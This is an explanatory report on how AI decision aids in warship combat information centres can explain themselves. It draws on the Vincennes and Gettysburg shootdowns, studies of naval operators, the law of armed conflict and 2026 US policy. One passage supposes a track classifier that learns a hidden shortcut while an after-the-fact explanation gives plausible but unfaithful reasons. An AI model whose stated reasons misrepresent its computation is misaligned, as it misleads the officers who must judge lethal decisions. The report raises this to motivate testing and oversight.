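# Explainability requirements for AI decision support in naval operations

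## What does it mean for a warship's decision aid to explain itself?

A decision aid is software that gives a person an analysis, ranking, prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Warships have carried such software for decades. Navies now want to build parts of it from learned models, such as neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules. An officer who doubts a written rule can ask to see it, but nobody can read a neural network that way. Commanders, lawyers and the authorities that approve equipment have therefore begun to ask for explanations of why a system produced a particular output. An explainability requirement makes providing such explanations a condition for buying or using the software.

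### The combat information centre

Much of this advice is meant for the combat information centre (CIC), the room in a warship where the crew assembles sensor data and controls the weapons. *Division Officer Training*, a US Navy information sheet archived by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the watch gathers information from radar, sonar, electronic intercepts, lookouts and intelligence reports, then sorts, displays, evaluates and passes it on, sometimes as a recommendation to command. The CIC was therefore giving advice long before anyone proposed putting a learned model in it.

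The commanding officer has the final word. The tactical action officer (TAO) fights the ship from the combat information center (CIC) on the commanding officer's behalf. According to the sheet, the commanding officer designates every TAO in writing and usually grants them authority to release weapons. Specialists in radar, electronic warfare, identification and weapons sit around the TAO. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes a typical US CIC as having more than 20 consoles with up to eight different interface formats, with some critical data still written on a whiteboard.

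These people look at tracks all day. A track is the combat system's running record of one detected object's position, speed, height, identity and history. To help identify an aircraft, the ship can use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. An aircraft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile, because its transponder may be broken, off or on the wrong setting.

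### From detection to a firing recommendation

Threat evaluation and weapons assignment (TEWA) is the work of ranking objects by the danger they pose and then matching weapons and sensors to them. Benaskeur, Irandoust and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Support Tool for Anti-Ship Missile Defence Operations*, lay out the chain around it as Canadian defence researchers understand it:

1. Sensors detect an object, and tracking software estimates its motion and predicts where it will go.
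2. The crew and the software work out what kind of object it is and whose side it is on.
3. Threat evaluation weighs the intent, capability and opportunity that each non-friendly object has to do harm, and produces a ranked list.
4. Engageability assessment strikes out responses that the ship cannot or may not make. The magazine may be empty, the target may sit in a radar's blind zone, or the rules of engagement (the orders that state when and how a force may use weapons) may forbid the shot.
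5. Weapons assignment pairs what is left with the targets and puts the engagements in order.

The output is a recommendation, and the TAO or the commanding officer accepts it or does not.

Steps 3 and 5 each produce a ranking, and the two can disagree. Irandoust and Benaskeur, in *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*, give a case with two incoming missiles. Call them A and B, and let B be the more dangerous. Each missile has an engageability score *E*, which is higher the more options the ship has against it and zero when there are none. The score for firing at B first and A second is

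*E*(B, now) × *E*(A, after the time it takes to engage B).

Suppose missiles A and B are approaching a ship, and B is the more dangerous. The decision aid scores each firing order by multiplying the number of options the ship has against the first missile now by the number it will have left against the second. If the ship engages B first, A will have entered the fire-control radar's blind zone by the time B is dealt with, leaving no options against A. If it engages A first, B will still be within radar coverage afterward. With made-up numbers of two options against each missile now and one left against B later, engaging B first scores 2 × 0 = 0 and engaging A first scores 2 × 1 = 2. The software therefore recommends engaging A first. An officer working down the threat list would start with B, so without a reason the advice looks like a mistake.

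### Where learned models come in

That arithmetic doesn't need machine learning. Learned models could be used at nearly every step of the chain, but public sources from 2025 and 2026 contain less evidence of them the closer a step is to the weapon.

Image classification is furthest along. On 22 October 2026 the company Applied Intuition announced a production contract to put its Intelligent Perception System on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers*, the system will combine camera and infrared feeds into one picture for the bridge watch, classify vessels in real time and raise an alert when one is on a dangerous course. The word "fields" overstates progress, because the Navy has bought the system but has not named the ships. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech*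 (2026) correctly treats the installation as still to come. In February the Navy secretary, John Phelan, said that an earlier kit from the same company "turns ships into learning systems", according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026), but the company says that the prototype collected thousands of hours of camera and sensor data and ran no production AI aboard.

The US Navy has awarded a contract of nearly $100 million for software that helps teach unmanned undersea vehicles to find mines, partly from side-scan sonar images, according to a Reuters article of 1 May cited in ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook*. Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz prompted the contract, so the software is being developed for a live operation. For submarines, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development*, a March 2026 review by Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar, cites an argument that machine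 learning can improve the classification of sonar contacts, given rigorous operational testing. This argument supports developing such a tool but does not show that one is in service.

The Pentagon was still looking for AI to identify missile threats in September 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Tools for ranking threats and pairing weapons with them are mostly still designs. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, Naval Postgraduate School, 2023) splits a naval engagement into 28 functions and scores eight AI methods against each on four criteria, including how much explanation the function demands. The study treats explanation as mandatory for confirming that a weapon has hit, and on that criterion it gives linear regression, a weighted sum of inputs, a score of +1 and neural networks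 −1. Its final map assigns threat prioritisation to linear regression and does not use neural networks for any function. The scores were the team's own judgements, so the map is best read as a record of what some naval engineers would be comfortable with. The Canadian planner CORALS, which Benaskeur and colleagues built to coordinate weapons against several missiles at once, has run in a laboratory, but it plans by reasoning about actions rather than by using a learned model.

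Planning happens largely ashore, in the US Navy's Maritime Operations Centers. One admiral has described tools that generate courses of action (candidate plans for a commander to choose from) as already active there, while another, in Taylor (2026), *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, still spoke of integrating AI as future work. The Navy's 2026 data and AI strategy, summarised in The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, aims to put language models aboard the ships themselves. Classified systems may be further along than any of this.

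### One aircraft, several kinds of explanation

"Explainable", "transparent" and "traceable" are different requirements, though people use the words as if they meant the same thing. An example shows how they differ. A ship's radar picks up an aircraft 40 miles away, flying at 10,000 feet and 250 knots. It is heading for the ship, close to an airlane but outside it, and it does not respond to IFF. The combat system labels it track 2206.

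Liebhaber and Feher summarise studies of how US Navy air-defence personnel judge aircraft like this invented one. The studies were part of the research that followed the cruiser USS Vincennes's misidentification of an airliner in the late 1980s. The officers used 18 cues in total, and each typically used six to 13. The six cues with the most weight were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its IFF response, intelligence reports, altitude, nearness to an airlane, and radar emissions. An officer starts with a guess, such as an airliner, and compares the track with how an airliner should behave. A poorer match leads the officer to rate the threat higher.

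Liebhaber and Feher describe a rule-based program that follows the same procedure. It is a fair example of an **interpretable model**, one whose working a person can follow without a second method to explain it. Near a coast, the program adds 0.2 to the threat rating for a speed of 250 knots and 1.8 for 500 knots. For track 2206, an officer could go down the list, see the small addition for speed and the larger penalties for height and IFF silence, and dispute any of them. The program's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers, which leaves about half the variation unexplained. However, the officers also differed among themselves, and the program's ratings stayed within the spread of theirs.

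A neural network trained on thousands of recorded tracks could replace the program and return only "hostile, 0.8". A **post-hoc explanation** is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model has run. A second program might look up earlier tracks that the network scored high, find what they share with track 2206, and print "no IFF reply, low altitude".

That explanation sounds right but may be false. An explanation's **faithfulness** is the degree to which it reflects what the model computed. Suppose that nearly all the hostile aircraft in the training data came from one stretch of coast, and that the network's score depends mostly on the bearing. Those aircraft also tended to fly low without answering IFF, so the second program would find these features in common and report them. Most officers would be satisfied, because IFF and altitude are on their own list.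 One check is to enter a valid IFF reply, change nothing else and run the network again. If the score stays at 0.8, the missing reply did not produce it.

**Transparency** is broader. It means letting people see what a system does, what data it uses, what its limits are and how certain its outputs are. For track 2206, the screen could show that the height comes from a single radar, that the last IFF query went out 20 seconds ago, and that the training data included few civil flights from this coast. None of this explains the 0.8, but a TAO might well prefer it to an explanation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats explainability as the backward-looking component of transparency, alongside "display transparency", a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Because usage differs, a navy should define either term if it writes it into a contract.

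**Traceability** is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version and steps led to an output. An analyst with a traceable system could load the same radar and IFF data into the same version of the network and get 0.8 again, but might still not know why the network produced it. Tracking the version will matter more on ships like the five destroyers, because Applied Intuition intends to send them updated models over the air while they are at sea, so the network aboard could change from one day to the next.

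**Accountability** means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision and can face consequences. Unlike the concepts above, it is not a property of software. If the TAO fires at track 2206, the written designation shows who held the authority, whatever was on the screen.

### Who wants the explanation

The operator at the console has the least time and wants the least text. Air-defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that they would like a small window beside the track that lists the cues and gives the threat as high, medium or low. They distrusted a numerical rating because it implied more precision than the judgement has. The National Academies committee concluded that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when workload is high, and that such explanations belong before the decision, if there is time, or in the review after the action. The operator also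 needs some protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick describes the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, as worrying about whether sailors will trust the software enough to use it and still keep thinking. A short list of cues would make automation bias worse if it misrepresented how the software reached its assessment.

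A commander approving an engagement more often wants to know why the software recommends this plan instead of the obvious one. In the case of the two missiles, the commander needs to be told about the blind zone, because a list of cues showing that B is dangerous would only make the plan more puzzling. Irandoust and Benaskeur argue that an officer who knows he will be held responsible may reject advice that he does not understand or that differs from the solution he had in mind. They want the software to convince him that its reasoning is sound, which is risky because a false reason can also be convincing. To guard against this, their design draws its arguments from the constraints the software checked and recorded while working out the plan.

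A certifier must decide whether the software is fit for use before it goes to sea, and so has to judge how the network will behave on tracks that nobody has recorded yet, such as track 2206. Ljulj and colleagues count verification and certification as the most significant technical barrier to operational use, because existing naval frameworks assume software with predictable behaviour and traceable requirements, whereas a learned model gets its behaviour from training data. They expect explanation methods to help but regard a full certification method as an open problem. A certifier learns very little from a good explanation of a single track, and would learn more from error rates by aircraft type, by region and with a degraded sensor, and from a deliberate search for shortcuts like the one through the bearing.

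An investigator who arrives afterwards has time, but depends on what the ship recorded. FAS's training sheet already calls for a CIC to keep a chronological watch log, which the watch officer signs at the end of each watch, and says that ships usually tape their radio circuits. These records cover what people did and said. To examine the model's advice, an investigator would also need the sensor data that went into the model, the version that was running and exactly what the screen showed at the time. In the laboratory where CORALS ran, a logging program stored every message that the other components published, and a ship would have to do roughly the same. Nobody could read such a record while an aircraft was closing on the ship, and the operator may want only the word "high" next to a track number. But if only that word survives, the investigator cannot tell whether the network or the radar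 was wrong.

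## Why do commanders want reasons from a machine?

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner on 3 July 1988. Its combat system was recording at the time, so investigators could compare the computer data, second by second, with the crew's memories, and the two did not match. In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on two US Navy fighters after its crew mistook them for cruise missiles. Both crews had information available that contradicted what they believed about the aircraft. Such cases make it easy to see why a commander would want reasons along with advice, but they support the demand for explainable AI less directly than they seem to.

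### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 with some 290 people aboard, left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late. The civil airport was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when its radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles. About seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing everyone aboard.

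The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had tracked the aircraft's height correctly throughout. The radar showed a steady climb to 13,500 feet at impact, and height reports from the airliner's transponder agreed. But the four large displays the captain was watching could not show height in real time. They gave only each track's position, course and speed, with a short text label. Anyone who wanted the height had to select the track at a console and read a number. The report lists altitude among the contents of that readout, but not rate of climb.

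The crew had misidentified the aircraft earlier. Transponders answer IFF queries in numbered modes, and Flight 655 replied throughout in Mode III with the code 6760, as its control tower had instructed. The sailor supervising identification checked the airline timetable when the track appeared, but the flight was running late. He then saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply appeared on a separate indicator, where the operator sets the interrogation range by hand. He had set the range to the airfield and did not change it as the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals farther than usual, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

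The main system links every IFF reply to a track, and it never recorded a Mode II reply for the airliner. The supervisor nevertheless announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuits, and another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen. A captain reading that label could not know that it came from a brief signal picked up by equipment pointed elsewhere.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free and was reportedly yelling by the end. The captain's chief air-defence adviser passed it on as fact, although both men could have checked the correct, rising altitude at their own consoles. The operators who were warning the aircraft by radio had been reading its height aloud as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 10,000, over about three minutes. Several of the crew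 later remembered a height of 7,800 feet at around the time of firing, when the recorded height was nearly 13,000.

A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The airliner first appeared as track 4474 and then became 4131. Within minutes the old number belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two men later remembered the airliner at about 445 or 450 knots, although the system never recorded it above 385 before the missiles hit. The timeline shows only one operator selecting the other aircraft, for five seconds, and the investigators could not recover what the captain and his adviser had selected, so the evidence does not establish that anyone read the wrong track.

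Nobody corrected the mistake, and most of the reasons had little to do with the computer. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person sure of the story rejects data that contradict it. The captain was busy with the boats, and crowded voice circuits made it hard to pass on information. He had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, leaving an officer who had not finished qualifying in the post meant to provide a second check. One man did jump up and say "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. Something similar happened aboard the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, where sailors took the aircraft for a regular pilgrim flight. One recalled reporting this to the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

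The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely. Only 20 to 30 seconds separated the first such report from the decision to fire. Even without the F-14 label, the track would have been an unidentified aircraft, assumed hostile, closing on a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that a captain relying only on the system's data might not have fired.

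If Crowe was right, a better display would not have saved the airliner, but he considered the errors one at a time, whereas the captain had weighed them together. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Captain Will Rogers later listed more than a dozen indications behind his decision. Among them, the recent F-14 deployment and the unanswered warnings were real, but the reported Mode II reply and descent were not. Rogers had many reasons but no quick way to tell which came from the sensors and which from an operator's mistake. Crowe himself asked for a mark on the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the Navy went on to study decisions under stress in a research programme called TADMUS.

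### USS Gettysburg and the returning fighters

The Navy released its investigation of the Gettysburg shooting in December 2025, with names and many of the conclusions blacked out. On the night of the shooting, the carrier Harry S. Truman was in the Red Sea, recovering jets after strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defence.

The problems had begun weeks earlier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, watchstanders described several intermittent IFF failures, including stale returns and replies that did not match other tracking data. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was also dropping out. Air Force Times, citing the 152-page document, reports that the strike group had done very little about the IFF failures. Gettysburg had operated with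 the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

That evening the carrier launched its strikes at about 5 p.m. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. The cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and it did not restore full coverage until shortly before it fired. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar problems. TWZ reports that the watchstanders did not know the IFF was not working. Observers aboard Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, but some were still approaching the carrier, and two of them were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly".

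At 11:25 p.m. UTC on 21 December (22 December local time), Gettysburg began firing on the two Super Hornets. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain, one of the officers who could have intervened, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

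The investigators concluded that the commanding officer had been wrong to fire, given the "totality of information available" to him. They acknowledged the faulty equipment but did not accept it as an excuse, because they believed he had been able to understand and mitigate the defects. The Navy relieved him about a month after the shooting. If a captain must answer for faults that his own watch team did not know about, he has a strong personal interest in knowing how far to trust what his screens show.

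The shorter account in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, too little questioning of decisions aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention the IFF or the data link. That makes the incident sound like a failure of teamwork alone, which is hard to reconcile with what naval officers told reporters at the release. According to TWZ, they said the IFF software problem had appeared across the surface fleet and the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

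### What an explanation could have changed

Neither case is known to have depended on a learned model. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter of human judgement. The two cases therefore show the harm done when a crew cannot see how good its data are and nobody tests a shared belief, but they are not evidence that explainable AI would have helped.

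In Gettysburg's case an explanation could even have made things worse. If the ship had carried a neural network for classifying tracks, and it had rated the returning jets as hostile because they gave no IFF reply, a faithful explanation would have cited the missing reply. The operators thought their IFF was working, so they would have taken this as good evidence and felt surer of their mistake. A warning that the IFF was failing would have helped them more, though it would have explained nothing about the model. On Vincennes the equivalent would have been a label that gave its source, such as "one Mode II reply, not matched to this track". Both measures make the data more transparent, and a navy could add them to a combat system that has no AI.

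Even good labels help only if someone reads them and speaks up. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that watchstanders across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. They failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for firmly challenging a colleague who is making a mistake. The investigators also thought that "physiological and psychological factors" may have impaired the watch team's understanding of what was happening. An on-screen explanation can't cure exhaustion or make up for the weeks that the cruiser and carrier spent apart when they should have been learning to work together.

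The Vincennes case gives even less support to the idea that more information would help. The air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on the console directly in front of him, yet when asked about the reports of a descent, he said of the men who made them, "I had no reason to doubt them." He might not have looked at another line of text either. A source shown on the shared screen might have given the man who called out "possible COMAIR" something to point to, but neither inquiry tested that.

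### What officers and mariners ask for

People who work at sea say they want reasons from a machine, but the published evidence is thin, and little of it comes from naval officers who make combat decisions.

*Trustable AI*, by Dorton and Harper, is the most relevant naval study. Its sponsors cleared it for release in March 2021. Dorton and Harper interviewed people who had worked as intelligence analysts or collectors, or had used intelligence as military decision-makers. They used the critical incident technique, a structured way of gathering accounts of real events. Each participant named an AI tool and recalled an event that had made them trust it more or less. This produced nine stories from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. The researchers then recorded which of about a dozen factors were present in each story.

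Explainability appeared in eight of the nine stories, including all five about lost trust, and the tool's usefulness appeared in six. Three of the five stories about lost trust also involved errors and false alarms. In one story, a ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation advice because he did not know how the tool had arrived at it. In another, search-and-rescue planners had fed a tool bad data and could not find the errors in its output. A signals-intelligence collector had a better experience. He knew his system's weaknesses, so he used it to flag signals that a person might miss but did not rely on it to classify them.

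Nine stories are too few to support a percentage, and memorable events are not necessarily typical. The category is also very broad, because Dorton and Harper count any understanding of what a tool does, and why and how it does it, whether or not the tool supplied that understanding. It covers both the signals collector's knowledge of his system's strengths and weaknesses and a written reason beside each output.

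Dorton and Harper open with an incident on a carrier off the coast of Virginia. A junior watchstander reported a dangerous aircraft or missile to the tactical action officer (TAO), who nearly sent the crew to battle stations before working out that the threat could not possibly be there. The watchstander did not know that somebody had set the software to label each track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. It took him nearly half the deployment to win back the TAO's trust. Dorton and Harper blame the software for not explaining its classification. A reason beside the track would have helped, but so would one sentence in the watchstander's training, since the setting applied to every track.

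In a July 2026 opinion piece, Babick argues that a destroyer's executive officer should insist on AI that is "bounded, transparent, and resilient". Much of his case concerns maintenance and record-keeping. If the software marks a fault as urgent, he wants the sailors on watch to see the model's confidence level and the pattern in past records that led to the warning. If it summarises the ship's logs, he wants the source data to stay visible, because the executive officer cannot otherwise tell whether the summary omits something important. His minimum condition is that the software must run aboard without a network connection. The argument is sensible, but it is one writer's opinion, and he offers no survey of executive officers to support it.

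The US Coast Guard is a military service, though the watchstanders in the next study work ashore and coordinate rescues. For *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (2024), Haque, Lapadula and colleagues visited the command centre in Boston several times. They interviewed the staff, watched them handle a simulated case and ran workshops in which the watchstanders proposed uses for AI and voted on them. The watchstanders also drew storyboards of the same tool working well and working badly. The paper does not give the number of participants.

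The proposals included software that would generate courses of action or recommend which boats and aircraft to launch, but the group voted for automating data entry. The researchers then built mock-ups that turned a distress call into a written record. The mock-ups highlighted the parts of the call that each generated phrase came from and underlined words the speech recognition might have got wrong. In one example, the software had transcribed "no oars" as "no, ours". One watchstander liked being able to check the source in the transcript directly, but the watchstanders also suggested taking the running transcript off the screen during a call, because it could distract or bias the person answering. They also worried about liability if the AI failed and about the time they would spend correcting it.

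The mock-ups had no working AI behind them. Haque and colleagues can therefore show what the watchstanders liked, but not whether the highlighting would help them catch an error.

The largest sample comes from merchant shipping. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), researchers recruited students, professionals and alumni through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. About half the respondents were captains or officers of the watch. A Belgian defence institute paid for the work, but the paper does not describe any respondents as naval.

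Respondents looked at still images of two developing collision situations, one clear and one crowded, and wrote down what they would do. They then saw the images again with advice from a "maritime assistant" and scores showing how much speed and rudder had contributed to it. The researchers simulated the assistant and made sure its advice was always correct. Most respondents found its output easy to understand, but their trust was lukewarm. They typically gave neutral answers to positive statements about the assistant, and their answers hardly changed between the two situations. Few said the advice had changed what they meant to do, which is unsurprising because their own answers had mostly been right already.

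*From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the survey's design, gives its aim as learning how explanations affect trust in such a tool and willingness to adopt it. The finished survey cannot show this, because it measured trust in the assistant only after respondents had seen the explanations, and no comparison group received the advice without them. The questions about explanations also had low internal consistency, so an average "explanation score" would mean little.

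In written comments, respondents thought that an assistant could save time and give young officers confidence. They also feared that an officer "would stop thinking by himself" and that juniors would never learn to judge traffic on their own. Several concerns were about unreliable input due to failed sensors, jamming, or false GPS signals that misreported the ship's position. The explanations in the survey would not have helped with these problems, because a score for speed and rudder looks the same whether or not the position used to calculate it is correct.

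## What do law and military policy require?

No treaty requires a navy to buy explainable software. The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks and leaves the choice of equipment to their government. Explainability and traceability come from principles that governments have written for their own armed forces, mostly since 2020. Governments can change or stop applying these principles, and in 2026 the United States prioritized adopting AI quickly over much of its earlier caution.

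### The officer's duties in an attack

The main treaty on how to conduct attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Britain has joined it and the United States has not, although many of its rules also bind non-members as customary law. Much of the protocol concerns civilians on land, but it also requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea to avoid killing civilians or damaging their property.

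Naval lawyers use the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), in which a group of experts restated the rules for naval war. Under the manual, those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must take "all feasible measures to gather information" about whether anything other than a military objective is in the area. They must also "do everything feasible to ensure that attacks are limited to military objectives". The US Naval War College published a more recent restatement, the *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, in 2023. The manuals do not bind states by themselves, but they draw on binding rules.

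These duties apply whether an officer's information comes from a lookout, a radar or a neural network, so the rules do not need to mention "explainability". Lawyers arrive at it by asking what an officer must know to carry out the duties. Suppose a TAO sees "hostile, 0.8" beside track 2206, the unidentified aircraft near an airlane. Before firing, he must do everything feasible to establish that it is a military objective. How much the 0.8 helps him depends on how often the network mistakes airliners for attackers, whether its training data included flights from this coast, and whether it relies on the same IFF equipment that he already doubts. If he knows none of this, he cannot judge how far to trust the number, and firing because of it would in effect leave the legal judgement to the software.

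The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, makes a similar argument about decision aids. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* contains the ICRC's observations on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In the ICRC's view, only humans can decide whether a target is lawful or whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. They may use software, but they need some way to assess its capabilities and limitations in the circumstances at hand. The ICRC therefore wants users to be able to "understand and challenge" a decision aid's output.

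These observations are the ICRC's interpretation of the law, and states do not have to adopt its design recommendations. They also do not require a tool to give a reason for every output. An officer could learn much about a tool's limits from error rates, training, and a display that shows which sensor supplied the data.

The best legal case for explaining individual outputs is that the officer has to judge one aircraft, and an error rate is only an average over many. The ICRC warns that learned models can fail in ways that nobody can anticipate in testing, and that an enemy's deception can quickly make training data obsolete. A network that made few mistakes in trials may therefore make many in a war. An explanation showing that the 0.8 depended mostly on the aircraft's bearing would give the officer a reason to discount that figure that past results could not, but only if the explanation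 were faithful.

The ICRC considers it unlikely that an officer could meet the duty to assess the available information by relying on a single AI output, and it recommends checking the output against another source. Even a faithful explanation is not another source. An explanation that cites a missing IFF reply, for example, only repeats the model's own input, so the crew would need something else, such as a visual identification by a friendly pilot.

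The ICRC is also concerned about software that merges several steps of a decision into one. Officers can now question an object's identification separately from its threat ranking. A tool that handled every step from detection to a firing recommendation and displayed only "engage track 2206" would leave the TAO to approve or reject the result, and the ICRC fears that he would become a "rubber stamp". Showing the intermediate results would let him question the identification even if he could not follow how the network made it.

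The law requires as much checking as is "feasible", which lawyers commonly take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A crew with an hour to plan a strike can examine far more than a crew with a missile approaching, so the law cannot require both to read the same explanation. The ICRC wants commanders to preserve time for deliberation, and points out that militaries have recognised slowing the tempo, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. A ship under missile attack may not be able to slow down. But if the console can show the basis of a rating at the press of a button, a lawyer could argue that checking it was feasible and that the officer should have done so.

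These duties also cover only some of the mistakes that worry commanders. They protect civilians and others whom the law shields from attack, so they would apply to an airliner like the one Vincennes shot down, but not to a navy's own fighter jets. When Gettysburg fired on the two Super Hornets, the Navy judged the captain by its own professional standards, and any requirement for better warnings about friendly aircraft would have to come from those standards.

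### Legal review, responsibility and investigation

Additional Protocol I also requires its parties to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty but conducts legal reviews of weapons under its own policy. A missile clearly needs such a review, but software that only advises may not, because it can be sold as an information system. A lawyer could argue that a navy adopts a new method of warfare when it lets a model shape its choice of targets, but the treaty does not settle the question.

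A review of a learned model is also harder to keep current, because the model may be updated at sea after lawyers have approved it in port. Their approval does not necessarily cover the new version. To review it, they would need at least a record of what changed and new test results.

After an attack, the law assigns responsibility to people. According to the ICRC, the person who makes a legal determination is responsible for it, along with their commanders and other superiors. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. A decision aid is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not apply to it directly. The ICRC concedes that the way these systems work may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. Philosophers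 dispute whether a person can fairly be held responsible for acting on advice that nobody could explain.

States must also investigate alleged war crimes by their own forces. The law does not specify what a ship's computer must record, but investigators can do little without a record like the one Vincennes's combat system kept. The duty to investigate therefore supports traceability more directly than it supports explanation, because investigators can test a preserved model, whereas an explanation produced at the time might be wrong.

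### American policy before 2026

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, covering decision aids as well as weapons. One is that AI should be "traceable". This requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how the department develops and operates it, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". A programme could meet this requirement with good records and training, even if nobody could explain why the system produced a particular output.

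The department's Directive 3000.09 covers only autonomy in weapons, though it is often quoted in broader debates about military AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The department has since updated it. The original directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, the Federation of American Scientists reported. Software that recommends a target to a TAO and waits for his decision does not fit that definition.

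However, the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. These include weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets, alert the operator to them or prioritize them. A threat-ranking tool built into a ship's weapon system could therefore fall under the directive, while a planning tool in a headquarters ashore would not. Where the directive applies, designers must make the interface readily understandable to trained operators, but this does not mean the system must give a reason for each output.

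### What changed in 2026

Since September 2025 the Defense Department has also used the name Department of War. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out a new approach in its AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Hegseth also listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles to rapid fielding.

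Hegseth gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" authority to waive requirements that do not come from a statute. He also ordered arrangements with suppliers that would let the department deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. This affects advice to commanders because one of the strategy's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A certifier who needs months to examine one version of a model would struggle to keep up.

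In the strategy, Hegseth uses "blockers" for obstacles such as slow certification, contracting and data-sharing rules. Defense One (2026) described the strategy more sweepingly, reporting that it treats "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as "blockers" to be eliminated. In a separate passage on "responsible AI", Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He does not mention the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09. But he orders officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy, and neither text is a statute, so the new board could presumably waive them for a particular project. The board could not, however, release the United States from the law of armed conflict.

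President Donald Trump went further in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and rescinds its associated guidance. It requires AI systems across the military and intelligence agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not use the words "explainable" or "traceable". It defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and take corrective action. A crew might meet that definition by noticing that a classifier was making mistakes and switching it off.

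Some of its provisions could still help an officer or an investigator. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Navy enforced this for software that receives updates at sea, it should at least know when a model had changed. Officials also had 120 days to develop a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations and to submit standard testing methods, although they may classify some of these. These measures would help users understand the tools better in general, but would not explain a particular recommendation.

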